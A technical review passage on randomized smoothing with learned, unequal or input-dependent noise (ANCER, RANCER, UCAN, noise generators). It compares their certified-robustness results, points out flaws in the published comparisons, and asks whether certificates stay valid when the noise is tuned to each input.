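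The curvature form follows from the reparameterised one. For standard normal noise, integration by parts gives E[ε_i h(ε)] = E[∂h/∂ε_i] for any well-behaved function h. Setting h = ∂_i f(x + σ⊙ε) and differentiating with respect to ε_i gives σ_i times a second derivative of f.

Learned noise therefore responds to the curvature of g, not its slope. At an input exactly on a flat decision boundary, the smoothed probability g is 0.5 and its slope is steepest, but its curvature is zero. More noise leaves g at 0.5 because the noisy copies still split evenly between the two sides. Away from the boundary, on the side where the class wins, g bends downward and noise lowers it. The curvature along feature i is proportional to w_i², where w_i is that feature's weight in the boundary's equation, so noise lowers g the most on features with weights of large magnitude. If x lies in a dip of g along some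 feature, for example in a small pocket where the network gets the class wrong, more noise on that feature raises the probability of the right class.

The relevant curvature is that of g, not f. If f outputs only class labels, it is flat everywhere except at its boundaries, where it jumps, but averaging over the noise makes g smooth. The identity also extends to correlated noise. A small change dΣ in the covariance matrix changes g by ½ tr(dΣ·H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. The eigenvectors of a second-derivative matrix, which Rumezhak and colleagues used in RANCER, are therefore a natural choice of axes for the noise.

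The three forms are equal on average, but their sampling errors differ greatly. For the flat boundary with 3,072 equally important features and p_A = 0.9, the score-function form needs about 34 million votes for the signal from one feature to equal its sampling error, even after the standard correction of subtracting p_A from each vote. If the network's probabilities instead change gradually, over a distance comparable to the noise, the reparameterised form needs only several thousand copies.

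This advantage shrinks as the boundary gets sharper, because fewer copies land where f has a gradient. A large β therefore brings soft smoothing closer to the votes but makes its gradients noisier. The score-function form is still the only sampling method of the two that works when the classifier returns only labels.

### Which quantity to maximise

The simplest objective is the radius of the largest ball inside the certified region, r·min σ_i. Adding noise to features other than the one with the smallest σ_i increases this radius only if it widens the gap. Extra noise usually narrows the gap, so the other noise scales tend to fall until they match the smallest.

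The proxy radius rewards noise on every feature but allows the region to become very narrow in a few directions. Eiras and colleagues therefore add a constraint. For each input, ANCER's problem is to

maximise r·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d) subject to r·min σ_i ≥ R_iso,

where R_iso is the best certified radius with isotropic noise. Any solution has at least the volume of the isotropic ball and contains that ball, so nothing is lost in any direction.

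This constraint is hard to enforce because the gap r changes whenever the scales change. Eiras and colleagues solve an easier version:

maximise r·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d) + κ·r·min σ_i subject to σ_i ≥ σ̄ for every i.

Here σ̄ is the best isotropic scale and κ is a positive weight. The added term rewards a large inner ball, but neither it nor the floor at σ̄ guarantees one. If σ̄ = 0.5 gives a gap of 2, and raising the noise on some features lowers the gap to 1.5, the inner ball's radius shrinks from 1.0 to 0.75 even though no scale has fallen. Eiras and colleagues say that the floor isn't strictly necessary but improved their results.

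For networks trained with plain noise, the final ball was at least as large as those from fixed noise and from isotropic noise tuned to each image on 94% of ImageNet photographs and 83% of CIFAR-10 images. For a network trained with MACER, this was true of only 50% of CIFAR-10 images. Solving the easier problem therefore often loses part of the isotropic ball that the original constraint would have protected.

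The floor also prevents the method from finding features that need less noise than the isotropic optimum. The best noise level for a feature at the floor might be σ̄ or a lower level such as σ̄/2.

A different approach leaves the certificate out of the objective and minimises the classifier's average loss on noisy copies, with either a reward for large noise, such as λ·Σ log σ_i, or a penalty whenever the smallest scale falls below a target. This avoids Φ⁻¹ and its extreme gradients, and the curvature identity still applies, with the smoothed loss in place of g. But someone has to choose λ or the target. A larger λ raises the noise on every feature, so the overall noise level partly reflects that choice. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a larger certified region, so the region has to be measured afterwards.

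### ANCER step by step

For each test image, the procedure of Eiras and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Find the isotropic scale σ̄ with the method of Alfarra and colleagues, and set every σ_i to σ̄.
2. Draw 100 noise vectors ε, form the copies x + σ⊙ε, and average the network's class probabilities over them.
3. Take the two highest averages, clamp them to between 0.001 and 0.999, and compute the gap.
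4. Compute the relaxed objective and its derivative with respect to every σ_i by backpropagation.
5. Update the scales with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent and ascent that adapts the step size for each variable.
6. Reset any scale below σ̄ to σ̄. This is the projection in "projected gradient ascent".
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been 100 updates.
8. Keep the scales fixed and certify the image as usual, with fresh noise and hard votes.

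With the uniform noise used against ℓ1 attacks, the gap doesn't involve Φ⁻¹, so the code doesn't clamp anything.

The whole process took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.6 seconds for fixed noise. On ImageNet it took 147 seconds, compared with 109.5. The 100,000 votes still take up most of the time, so learning thousands of noise scales takes less time than certifying with them.

While the top average exceeds 0.999, the gap has no gradient, so the volume term pushes all the scales up equally. The scales can begin to reflect the network's sensitivity only once the noise is strong enough to bring the average down to that threshold. For an image that is very easy for the network to classify, this may take many of the 100 updates.

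Adam also limits how much the scales can grow. It divides each feature's step by the recent size of that feature's gradient, so a scale typically moves by no more than about one learning rate per update, however large its gradient. For example, with a starting scale of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, 100 updates can raise a scale to about 1.5 at most. This limit applies even to a feature that the network ignores completely, which could tolerate unlimited noise.

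The procedure draws 10,000 noisy copies per image in total. In the idealised example with 3,072 equally important features, that is barely enough to tell one feature's signal from its sampling error. Influential features are easier to detect because the number of copies needed is inversely proportional to the square of a feature's weight, so a feature with ten times the typical weight needs about a hundredth as many. Strong contrasts in a learned pattern are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between neighbouring pixels, which can easily be sampling error.

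### Where the objective and the certificate differ

Gradient ascent increases a different quantity from the one the final step certifies, mainly because the ascent uses the network's probabilities and the certificate uses its votes. Suppose a network gives "panda" a probability of 0.6 and "gibbon" 0.4 on every noisy copy. The soft gap is only 0.25, but the vote is unanimous, and 100,000 copies certify a gap of 3.8. The soft gap makes this input look fragile, so the ascent might reduce the noise to raise the network's confidence, even though no vote was at risk.

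The opposite can also happen. If the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.99 on 45% of copies and 0.4 on the other 55%, with the remaining probability going to "gibbon", then "panda" has the higher average probability, 0.67, but "gibbon" wins the vote. Gradient ascent would then enlarge the region for "panda" while the certificate covers "gibbon".

The other differences are smaller:

- The objective uses the actual runner-up, while the standard certificate gives all the remaining probability to a single rival.
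- The objective uses an estimate from 100 copies, while the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from 100,000.
- Clamping at 0.999 hides any improvement above a gap of 3.1, although the certificate can go up to 3.8.

These mismatches can make the learned noise worse than it could be, but a certificate for noise held at the chosen scales is still valid. That certificate depends only on fresh votes, which are needed because gradient ascent favours scales that happened to do well on its own random draws. A simple safeguard against a bad result is to estimate the certified region for both the initial and the learned noise, keep the better one, and certify it with new samples.

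Súkeník and colleagues object more fundamentally to the methods of Alfarra, Eiras and their colleagues. They argue that the certificates lack a formal guarantee when the noise varies with the input, and better optimisation would not fix that.

### Searching without gradients

Gradients may not be necessary when the only noise parameter to choose is a single isotropic scale, σ. Kung and Chen (2023), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, plotted the certified radius against σ for individual images. Most of the curves were quasiconcave. They rose to a single peak and then fell, as the radius did for the class confined to an interval.

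They checked about 20 values of σ per image, on two CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. Between 90% and 98% of the curves passed the test for quasiconcavity. At most 16% passed the stricter test for concavity, which requires the curve to bend downward everywhere, and none did on ImageNet. These percentages are upper limits, since a curve could break either condition between the tested values.

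With a single peak, bisection is enough:

1. Take the midpoint σ of the search interval.
2. Estimate the radius slightly above and slightly below σ, using 500 noisy copies for each.
3. If the radius is larger above, discard the lower half of the interval. Otherwise discard the upper half.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

If both radii are zero, as happens when the noise is far too strong, the algorithm's previous move determines which half it keeps. At the end it compares the result with the original σ and keeps whichever gives the larger radius. Six rounds starting from the interval between 0.12 and 0.50 find the peak to within 0.006, using about 6,000 forward passes through the network and no backward passes.

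On a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 41% to 54% at radius 0.5 and from 23% to 31% at radius 1.0, and added only 7% to the certification time. When Kung and Chen ran the gradient method of Alfarra and colleagues, it reached 44% and 23% at the same radii and added 14% to the certification time. That comparison probably understates the gradient method, because Alfarra and colleagues originally reported an improvement from 20% to 28% at radius 1.0, proportionally larger than the improvement from bisection.

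Kung and Chen give two explanations for the weaker results of gradient ascent. The stronger one is that gradient values varied wildly with only a few noisy copies, whereas the sign of the change in radius, which is all that bisection uses, hardly ever varied with more than 500. The other is the lack of concavity, which isn't convincing on its own, because on any curve with a single peak the exact gradient points toward the peak, and small enough steps will reach it. Without concavity, there is no longer the standard guarantee of how quickly they will do so.

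Sampling error also explains a disagreement about grid search, which tries many values of σ. Alfarra and colleagues gave it 200 evaluations per image, the same number as their own method, and found that it did worse than leaving σ fixed. With so few noisy copies at each value, the σ that scores best often does so by chance. Kung and Chen ran a full certification at each of 24 values, and grid search nearly matched bisection, but it took 156 seconds per image compared with 7 for bisection.

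Bisection searches by repeatedly halving a single interval, so it doesn't extend to thousands of separate scales. Once gradient ascent has found a pattern, bisection could still tune its overall strength by searching for the best common factor by which to multiply all the scales.

A further alternative replaces sampling with a calculation of how the noise spreads through the network. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns noise with covariance Σ into noise with covariance WΣWᵀ, and this is exact. Nonlinear layers need approximations. The crudest treats the whole network as linear around x. If m is the difference between the top two scores and J_i is its derivative with respect to feature i, then

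r ≈ m / √(J₁²σ₁² + … + J_d²σ_d²).

This formula has simple derivatives and takes a single backward pass. However, it describes the network only very close to x, and smoothing noise moves inputs much farther away. With σ = 0.5 on each of 3,072 features, a typical noisy copy is about 28 units from the original image, while the certified radii are around 1. The approximation can also err in either direction, so it proves nothing about the smoothed classifier. It can suggest starting values for the noise scales, but certification still requires the votes.

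## Where does the learned matrix come from, and how much does it gain?

ANCER uses gradient ascent to learn a separate noise matrix for each test image. A developer can instead learn one matrix for a whole dataset, or train a noise generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs the noise scales for it. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) computes its matrices from statistics of the training data, with no certificate in the objective. Some of these designs train the classifier along with the noise, so their gains are hard to compare with ANCER's.

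### A fresh matrix for every input

ANCER leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Eiras and colleagues tested it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 18 and 50 layers. All the networks had learned from images with isotropic noise. Some had plain noise training, some had MACER training, and some had SmoothAdv training, which adds adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. The table gives average certified radii, and in the last column ANCER's average proxy radius:

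| Network | Fixed noise | Isotropic noise tuned per image | ANCER | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain noise | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, plain noise | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |

For the plain CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from 51% with fixed noise to 62% with tuned isotropic noise and 77% with ANCER. At radius 1.0 the figures are 27%, 39% and 53%. The networks that do best under fixed noise gain the least, so ANCER reverses the ranking of the three training methods on CIFAR-10.

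The ellipsoids are only mildly stretched. The ratio of the proxy radius to the ball's radius equals the geometric mean of the noise scales divided by the smallest scale. The averages give a ratio of roughly 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.2 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement on ImageNet is an increase in the ball's radius.

Eiras and colleagues used networks trained at three or four noise levels and reported the best result at each radius, so no single classifier achieves these averages. This is how fixed noise averages 1.098 on ImageNet, although none of the plain networks that Zhai and colleagues measured exceeded 0.863. The same selection applies to every column, so it doesn't obviously favour ANCER. For one SmoothAdv network trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, the average radius is 0.565 with fixed noise, 0.694 with tuned isotropic noise and 0.871 with ANCER. ANCER's relative gain over tuned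 isotropic noise is slightly larger here than in the combined figures.

The MACER row is weaker evidence for ANCER than the higher average radius suggests, because the gain comes from radii above 2.5, which only 9% of the images reach. Up to radius 2.5, the area under the reported accuracies is about 0.92 for fixed noise and 0.88 for ANCER. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy is 24% with fixed noise and 15% with ANCER. Sun and colleagues identified this weakness of average radii.

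Against ℓ1 attacks, where the noise is uniform, unequal scales enlarge the guaranteed ball much less. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ1 radius rises from 0.775 with fixed noise to 0.946 with tuned isotropic noise and 0.980 with ANCER, whose proxy radius is 1.104. On ImageNet, the ball hardly grows, although the proxy radius doubles.

The ℓ1 baseline is also weaker than the method it represents. It uses RS4A, an earlier training method whose designers tried noise levels up to 3.5, but Eiras and colleagues stopped at 1.0 for lack of computing power. They report 6% for ANCER on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 1.5, whereas Hong and colleagues list 55% for the original RS4A networks with isotropic noise. At radius 1.0 the results are about equal, with 63% for ANCER and 62% for the original RS4A networks.

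### Why a larger volume can bring a larger ball

ANCER mainly maximises volume, so it's surprising that the ball inside the ellipsoid grows so much. The ball's radius is the gap times the smallest noise scale, and Eiras and colleagues examined the two factors separately on a SmoothAdv network for CIFAR-10. They gave the isotropic method 100 extra updates in case it had stopped too early. After these updates, ANCER's smallest scales were distributed much like the isotropic scales, but its gaps were clearly larger. They attribute the larger gaps to the learned noise being better aligned with the decision boundaries, which makes the smoothed classifier more confident.

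The extra updates are a weak check, because 100 updates at the step size Alfarra and colleagues used move σ by only about 0.02. But an isotropic scale that stopped too low wouldn't explain the result anyway, because extra noise normally narrows the gap, and here the gap widens when ANCER adds noise.

The derivatives of the gap suggest how this can happen. At the best isotropic scale σ, a small change in σ leaves the radius σr unchanged, so

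r + σ · (∂r/∂σ₁ + … + ∂r/∂σ_d) = 0.

This condition fixes the sum of the derivatives at −r/σ but allows some of them to be positive. More noise on the features with positive derivatives would widen the gap. An isotropic method can't add that noise without adding it to all the other features. ANCER can raise the noise scales of those features alone, which widens the gap without lowering the smallest scale.

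For example, suppose an input lies at the origin, and its class covers the region where the first feature is between −1.5 and 1.5, except for a thin strip where the second feature is between 0.3 and 0.6, which belongs to a rival class. The best isotropic noise has a σ of about 0.9, which gives p_A = 0.80 and a radius of 0.75. If we raise only the second feature's scale to 3, the noisy copies spread out so far that few land in the strip. Then p_A rises to 0.87 and the radius of the ball rises to 1.01.

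Eiras and colleagues didn't report these derivatives, so it isn't certain that real networks gain in this way. But the account fits the ℓ1 results. With uniform noise the gap is p_A − p_B, which can't exceed 1. If nearly all of an image's noisy copies get the same class, its gap is already close to 1, so extra noise on tolerant features adds volume but can barely increase the gap.

### Rotated axes

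RANCER, the method of Rumezhak and colleagues, also optimises each image separately, but it first rotates the axes to match the eigenvectors of the loss function's second-derivative matrix. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet from the ANCER experiments:

| Noise | Accuracy at radius 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | Average radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
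| Fixed | 56% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Isotropic, tuned per image | 38% | 15% | 7% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANCER | 75% | 43% | 22% | 7% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| RANCER | 81% | 48% | 28% | 11% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

(The averages appear in their tables as whole numbers, evidently in hundredths.)

Rotation adds four to six percentage points at each of these radii. The absolute figures are far below those of Eiras and colleagues, who reported 77% for ANCER at radius 0.5. The sudden drop with fixed noise suggests that Rumezhak and colleagues used a single network trained with little noise. Tuned isotropic noise also does worse than fixed noise at radius 0.25, which casts some doubt on the starting point for both ANCER and RANCER.

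The rotation may not account for all of the gain. RANCER's algorithm also lets each scale fall somewhat below its isotropic starting value, which ANCER doesn't allow, and Rumezhak and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

They also tried to skip the gradient ascent by using the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix as the noise scales. This puts the most noise in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, which they argued are the least robust and so need the most smoothing. It added too much noise and worsened the certificates, even when the eigenvalues were only starting values for the ascent. The curvature identity predicts this, since noise loses the most votes in directions where the class probability bends sharply downward.

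### One matrix for a whole dataset

Learning a single matrix is attractive because the noise no longer depends on the input. The evidence on whether it works is mixed.

Eiras and colleagues averaged the matrices ANCER had found for individual CIFAR-10 images and certified every image with the averaged matrix. On the SmoothAdv network trained with σ = 1.0, the average radius was 0.329, well below the 0.565 from fixed isotropic noise. They concluded that unequal noise has to be tuned to each input because decision boundaries differ so much between inputs.

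Their figures point to another possible cause. When every image gets the same matrix, the ratio of the two average radii is exactly the geometric mean of the scales divided by the smallest scale. The average proxy radius was 0.379, so the ratio is 1.15. With a separate matrix for each image, it is about 1.14. Averaging therefore didn't flatten the pattern, which it would have done if the images had nothing in common. But accuracy at radius 0 fell from 45% to 29%, which suggests that the averaged noise was too strong. Scaling the matrix down, or training the network with it, might have recovered much of the loss.

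In their UCAN framework, Hong and colleagues tried both a hand-designed noise pattern and a learned one. The hand-designed noise has zero mean, and its scale grows with the squared distance from the centre of the image, on the assumption that the main object is usually there. For the learned pattern, a network of five linear layers outputs a scale and a mean shift for every pixel. Its input is constant, so once trained it always outputs the same values. The network and the classifier are trained together on a loss that combines the classification error on noisy images with a reward for large noise scales. The reward is either the average scale, to enlarge the volume, or the smallest scale, to enlarge the ball.

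The learned pattern increased the certified volume considerably compared with isotropic noise, but increased the radius only a little. The hand-drawn pattern slightly lowered certified accuracy measured by radius on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues explain that a fixed pattern improves accuracy by reducing the noise on important pixels, which lowers the smallest noise scale, on which the radius depends. The volume hardly changes because higher scales on other pixels offset the reduction.

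### Noise generators

A generator costs more to train but can give each image its own noise without any gradient ascent at test time. Hong and Hong built one in 2022 from four convolutional layers, with one output for the noise scales and one for the mean shifts. They trained it together with a classifier on three losses:

- the classification error on noisy images, using five noise samples per image;
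- the relative distance between the smallest noise scale and a chosen target σ₀;
- the length of the mean shift, to discourage large distortions.

UCAN's version for individual images uses two networks. The first computes the mean shift from the image, and the second computes the noise scales from the shifted image. Hong and colleagues replaced the target σ₀ with the reward for large scales that they used in their dataset-wide design.

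Both papers use ResNets with 110 layers on CIFAR-10. The table gives their certified accuracy there alongside ANCER's:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed isotropic noise, 2019 networks | 83% | 43% | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| ANCER, MACER networks | 84% | 67% | 34% | 15% | 11% |
| ANCER, plain noise networks | 86% | 77% | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| Hong and Hong | 84% | 68% | 55% | 45% | 36% |
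| UCAN, by radius | 85% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| UCAN, by proxy radius | 86% | 82% | 74% | 68% | 61% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 19% with fixed noise, 39% with Hong and Hong's method, and 50% with UCAN. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, UCAN still reached 97% at radius 2.25.

The generators' lead over ANCER at large radii is very large, but unequal noise scales probably aren't the main reason. Hong and colleagues also report certifying 48% of CIFAR-10 images against an attacker who can change every feature by up to 16/255, which is a change with a Euclidean length of up to 3.48. With 100,000 samples the gap can't exceed about 3.8, so the smallest noise scale on these images must be at least 0.91. The settings they give limit every scale to at most 1, so all 3,072 scales lie between 0.91 and 1, and the noise is almost isotropic.

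Ordinary networks do badly under noise this strong. The SmoothAdv network of Eiras and colleagues, with fixed noise of σ = 1.0, classified 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified only 5% at radius 2.5. Hong and Hong found a similar advantage on ImageNet, where their classifier got 57% right with σ₀ = 1.0, compared with 44% for fixed noise of σ = 1.0. Yet their training is designed to give every feature at least as much noise as in the fixed case.

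The mean shift is the most likely explanation. The generator computes it from the clean image, so the shift can carry information about the class that the noise would otherwise destroy. Hong and colleagues observe that their generator produces large shifts to compensate for the strong noise. They don't report a run with the shift fixed at zero, which would show how much the scales contribute. Without that test, the generator results are little evidence of how much learning a covariance matrix helps, even if the certificates do bound real attacks.

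### Problems in the published comparisons

Hong and colleagues advertise improvements of up to 182.6% over the best earlier method. The 182.6% is a relative gain on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, where they certify 65% of images and the best earlier method they list certifies 23%. Several of their other comparisons have errors or mismatched baselines.

For ANCER on CIFAR-10, the UCAN paper lists the results from the MACER networks, which are lower at every radius than those from the plain networks. The paper's percentage gains don't match that row. The gains of 5.2% and 45.3% at radii 0.5 and 1.0 only fit the plain networks' results of 77% and 53%. At radius 0.25 the paper reports a gain of 2.5%, but the plain networks reached 85% there, above UCAN's 83%. The text gives ANCER 31% at radius 1.25, which is its result at 1.5. It also compares UCAN's 75% at radius 1.25 with 1% for RANCER, although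 RANCER's figure appears to come from a network trained with little noise.

For ImageNet, the UCAN paper lists ANCER's results on the SmoothAdv networks. Measured by radius, UCAN is behind ANCER at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and ahead from 2.0 onwards. The largest claimed gain, 121.1%, compares UCAN's proxy-radius result at 3.5 with an older method's 19%. Eiras and colleagues reported no results beyond 3.0, where ANCER had 32%, so ANCER's result at 3.5 may well be above 19%.

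That comparison also mixes two measures, since UCAN's proxy radii measure volume and the ANCER figures beside them measure the ball inside the ellipsoid. A fair comparison would use ANCER's proxy radii, which are larger.

UCAN's two sets of results can't come from the same classifier with the same noise. The proxy radius is never smaller than the certified radius, so accuracy measured by proxy radius should be at least as high as accuracy measured by certified radius. But it is lower on CIFAR-10 from radius 1.0 upwards, and on MNIST at every radius. At radius 0 the two accuracies should be equal, because both count the correct predictions on which the procedure doesn't abstain, but on ImageNet they are 71% and 65%.

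The two versions of the loss probably explain this, with one model trained for volume and another for radius. There's nothing wrong with that, but it undercuts the claim that UCAN offers a large radius and a large volume at once. (There is also a copying error. The MNIST results for fixed noise are identical to the CIFAR-10 results at all ten radii.)

Better baselines would remove some of UCAN's gains at small radii but leave most of its lead at large ones. The certificates against changes to every feature add little independent support because, when converted to Euclidean length, they nearly reproduce the radius results, with 70% certified at a length of 1.74 in one table and at a radius of 1.75 in the other.

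For ℓ1 attacks, Hong and colleagues compare UCAN only with two isotropic methods, not with ANCER. ANCER had already reached 84% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 0.5, the same as UCAN's best. At radius 1.0, UCAN reaches 82% and ANCER 63%.

### Computing costs

A generator adds almost nothing to the time for certifying an image, because it runs once while the classifier runs 100,000 times. The methods that optimise each image separately are slower:

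| Method and dataset | Seconds per image, fixed noise | Seconds per image, learned noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCER, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| ANCER, ImageNet | 109.5 | 147.0 | 1.3 |
| RANCER, CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Generator, ImageNet | 27.09 | 27.43 | 1.01 |

Only the ratios are comparable, because each group used different hardware. Much of ANCER's extra time on ImageNet is spent finding the isotropic starting point, which alone brings the total to 136 seconds.

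Two papers, one by Hong and Hong and the other by Hong and colleagues, report exactly the same generator times, even though they are three years apart and use different designs. The later figures are therefore probably not a new measurement. A second small network would hardly change the times. Training UCAN's generator for individual images took about 32 minutes on one H100, a powerful graphics processor.

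ANCER and RANCER require no training and work with any network whose gradients are available. But they repeat the optimisation for every input, and they store earlier certificates and check each new one against them, which takes longer as the collection grows. A single matrix for the whole dataset adds no work per input.

### Matrices set from the data or the threat

Computing a matrix from data statistics takes little compute and doesn't require a trained generator. Erdemir and colleagues did this for tabular data used in malware detection, credit scoring and spam detection, where treating all features alike makes little sense. A credit application may list age, income and number of dependents, which have different units and are correlated. An attacker who alters malware has to keep the program working, so some features can't change.

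Their matrix Ω shapes the perturbations in adversarial training. Instead of limiting the length of a perturbation δ, they limit the length of Ωδ. They considered several choices:

- **Covariance of the data.** The limit becomes √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data. This is the Mahalanobis distance. It allows larger changes to features that vary a lot, and it favours changes that follow the usual correlations.
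- **Importance of each feature.** Each feature's allowance is proportional to its correlation with the label, or to its Shapley value, a measure of how much it contributes to a model's output.
- **Expert knowledge.** A mask allows changes only to features that a known type of attack can alter.

The covariance version has the same form as the certificate for correlated Gaussian noise, but its matrix describes how the data vary instead of how much noise a classifier tolerates. The importance version gives the most important features the largest allowance, so that the classifier learns to withstand large changes in them. A matrix optimised for a finished classifier tends to do the opposite: it gives less noise to features where noise would lose votes.

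For Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues used a public dataset with 2,381 features and 600,000 labelled training files. They matched the average perturbation size across the training methods and attacked the resulting networks with altered programs. Every network trained with non-uniform perturbations stopped more attacks than the one trained with uniform perturbations. The covariance of the harmless files alone came closest to the expert mask in most settings. These results cover only the attacks tested, so they don't certify robustness. Erdemir and colleagues also adapted randomized smoothing and a linear-programming method to non-uniform limits, and report better certification than with uniform ones.

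*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sets the noise by hand according to what an attacker can control. The classifiers are large language models that read records of network traffic and label them as harmless or as a type of attack. An attacker can choose the size of the packets they send, for example, but not the server's replies. The method adds equal noise to the 14 to 27 features the attacker directly controls and none to the rest. It fine-tunes the model on records with the same noise, and the certificate covers only changes to the features that receive noise.

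This beat isotropic noise by up to 72 percentage points of certified accuracy, but most of that gap came from an unfair baseline. The isotropic version used a model fine-tuned with noise on only the controllable features, then added noise to all features at test time. When Li trained the baseline with isotropic noise as well, the advantage on one dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 points. ANCER's results don't have this problem, since its networks were trained with isotropic noise and any mismatch puts ANCER at a disadvantage. The generators' results might have it, because their classifiers train with the learned noise while most baseline figures come from other papers.

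Li also put the noise on randomly chosen features, with matching training, and certified accuracy stayed within 2 points on average. High certified accuracy is therefore not evidence that the noise is on the right features. The random version certifies changes to features that the attacker may be unable to change, and it leaves out some that the attacker can change.

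## Is the guarantee still valid when the noise is tuned to the input?

A certificate computed with tuned noise is valid for a classifier that keeps using that same noise, but a deployed system usually doesn't. Write g(x; Σ) for the class that wins the vote on copies of x with noise covariance Σ. The theorem behind the ellipsoid shows that, for every δ inside it,

g(x + δ; Σ(x)) = g(x; Σ(x)).

Both sides use Σ(x), the noise chosen for the clean input. A system that tunes its noise to whatever it receives will choose Σ(x + δ) for the altered input, so its users need a different statement:

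g(x + δ; Σ(x + δ)) = g(x; Σ(x)).

The system can't avoid the problem by using Σ(x) both times, because after an attack it receives only x + δ and can't determine x. A certificate of the first kind is a frozen certificate, because it holds the noise at the values chosen for the clean input.

### How a frozen certificate can fail

Suppose there is a single feature and f(z) = sign(z). The system adds noise with a scale of 1 and a mean shift of 100·sign(x). At x = 0.01 the noisy copies centre on 100.01, so all 100,000 votes are positive and the frozen certificate gives a radius of about 3.8. If an attacker subtracts 0.02, the input becomes −0.01, the shift becomes −100, and every vote is negative. The frozen certificate is still true for a shift held at +100, where the input would have to move by about 100 to change the answer, but it doesn't apply to the system under attack, where the shift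 changes with the input.

A mean shift is a preprocessing step. The system replaces x by x + μ(x) and then smooths around the new point, so the smoothing does not protect the step that computes μ. Any undefended classifier could get large frozen radii if the system used it to guess the class of x and then shifted the input deep into that class's region before adding noise. If the noise scale σ is constant and μ changes by at most M units per unit change in x, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the centre by at most (1 + M)‖δ‖, and the valid radius is the frozen one divided by 1 + M. In the example, M is infinite. For a neural network without special constraints, M can be very large.

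Changing the noise scale can cause the same failure without any shift. Let f return class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere, and suppose the system chooses σ = 0.2 at x = 0 but σ = 3 at x = 0.01. At x = 0 the vote is unanimous for A, with a frozen radius of 0.76. At x = 0.01 about 74% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so B wins, with a frozen radius of about 1.9. Each input lies inside the other's certified region, so the two guarantees contradict each other.

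These noise functions are contrived, and a trained generator may vary much more gently. But a frozen certificate includes no check on that.

### The soundness theorem for UCAN

Hong and colleagues describe the problem accurately, but as a weakness of earlier methods. They say the noise in those methods depends on the perturbation as well as the input, while UCAN's scales σ(x) and shifts μ(x) depend only on the clean input and stay the same for every perturbed version of it. For noise generated separately for each input, they then prove that if a class wins the vote at x, g(x + δ) is the same class for every δ whose rescaled length is below the usual limit.

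Whether the guarantee is valid depends on what g(x + δ) means. In the proof, it is the vote on x + δ + μ(x) + σ(x)⊙ε, with the shift μ(x) and the scales σ(x) both taken from the clean input x. The theorem is therefore the ordinary anisotropic theorem with μ(x) and σ(x) treated as constants. It is correct once the algebra is repaired, but it covers only the frozen classifier, which keeps the same shift and scales when the input is perturbed.

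UCAN's own prediction procedure is a different classifier. Like ANCER, it tunes its noise to the input it receives, which may already have been attacked. Its first step is to generate the shift and the scales from that input. The theorem does not establish whether the generator's output at x + δ is close enough to its output at x.

Hong and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that certification is inherently about the clean input. They say that the radius always depends on class probabilities measured at x, and that the certified region "conceptually" ensures robustness without anyone adding noise to perturbed inputs. The first point is true of all randomized smoothing. But in the standard method, the votes at x also prove something about how the system will classify other inputs. This makes the certificate useful against an attacker, because an attack requires the system to classify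 a perturbed input x + δ.

The theorem does protect a real system in one arrangement, where a trusted party sees the clean input first, computes the noise parameters and sends them over a channel that the attacker can't alter. The system can then use Σ(x) on whatever input arrives. Most uses of a classifier don't fit this arrangement.

The gap matters a great deal for the generator results because the smoothing does not protect the mean shift, which probably produces their large radii. Until someone bounds how fast the shift can change with the input, those radii are not guarantees for the deployed classifier.

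Researchers have proposed several ways to get a valid guarantee. All of them assume isotropic noise, with a single scale σ(x) for each input, except ANCER's version of the first method below.

### Remembering earlier certificates

Alfarra and colleagues add a memory to the classifier. For each input it has processed, the system stores the input, the predicted class and the certified region, and it never lets regions with different classes overlap. When a new input arrives, the system tunes the noise, computes a prediction and a region as usual, and compares them with everything in memory:

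- If the new region overlaps only regions of the same class, the system stores it unchanged.
- If the new input lies inside an old region with a different class, the system switches to the old class and shrinks the new region to fit inside the old one.
- If the new input lies outside such a region but the two regions overlap, the system keeps its prediction and shrinks the new region until they no longer do.

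In the interval example, suppose x = 0 arrives first. The system stores class A with a radius of 0.76. When x = 0.01 arrives, the system overrules the vote for B and returns A with a radius of 0.75. If the inputs arrive in the opposite order, both get class B. The system is consistent in either case, but its answers depend on which input arrives first.

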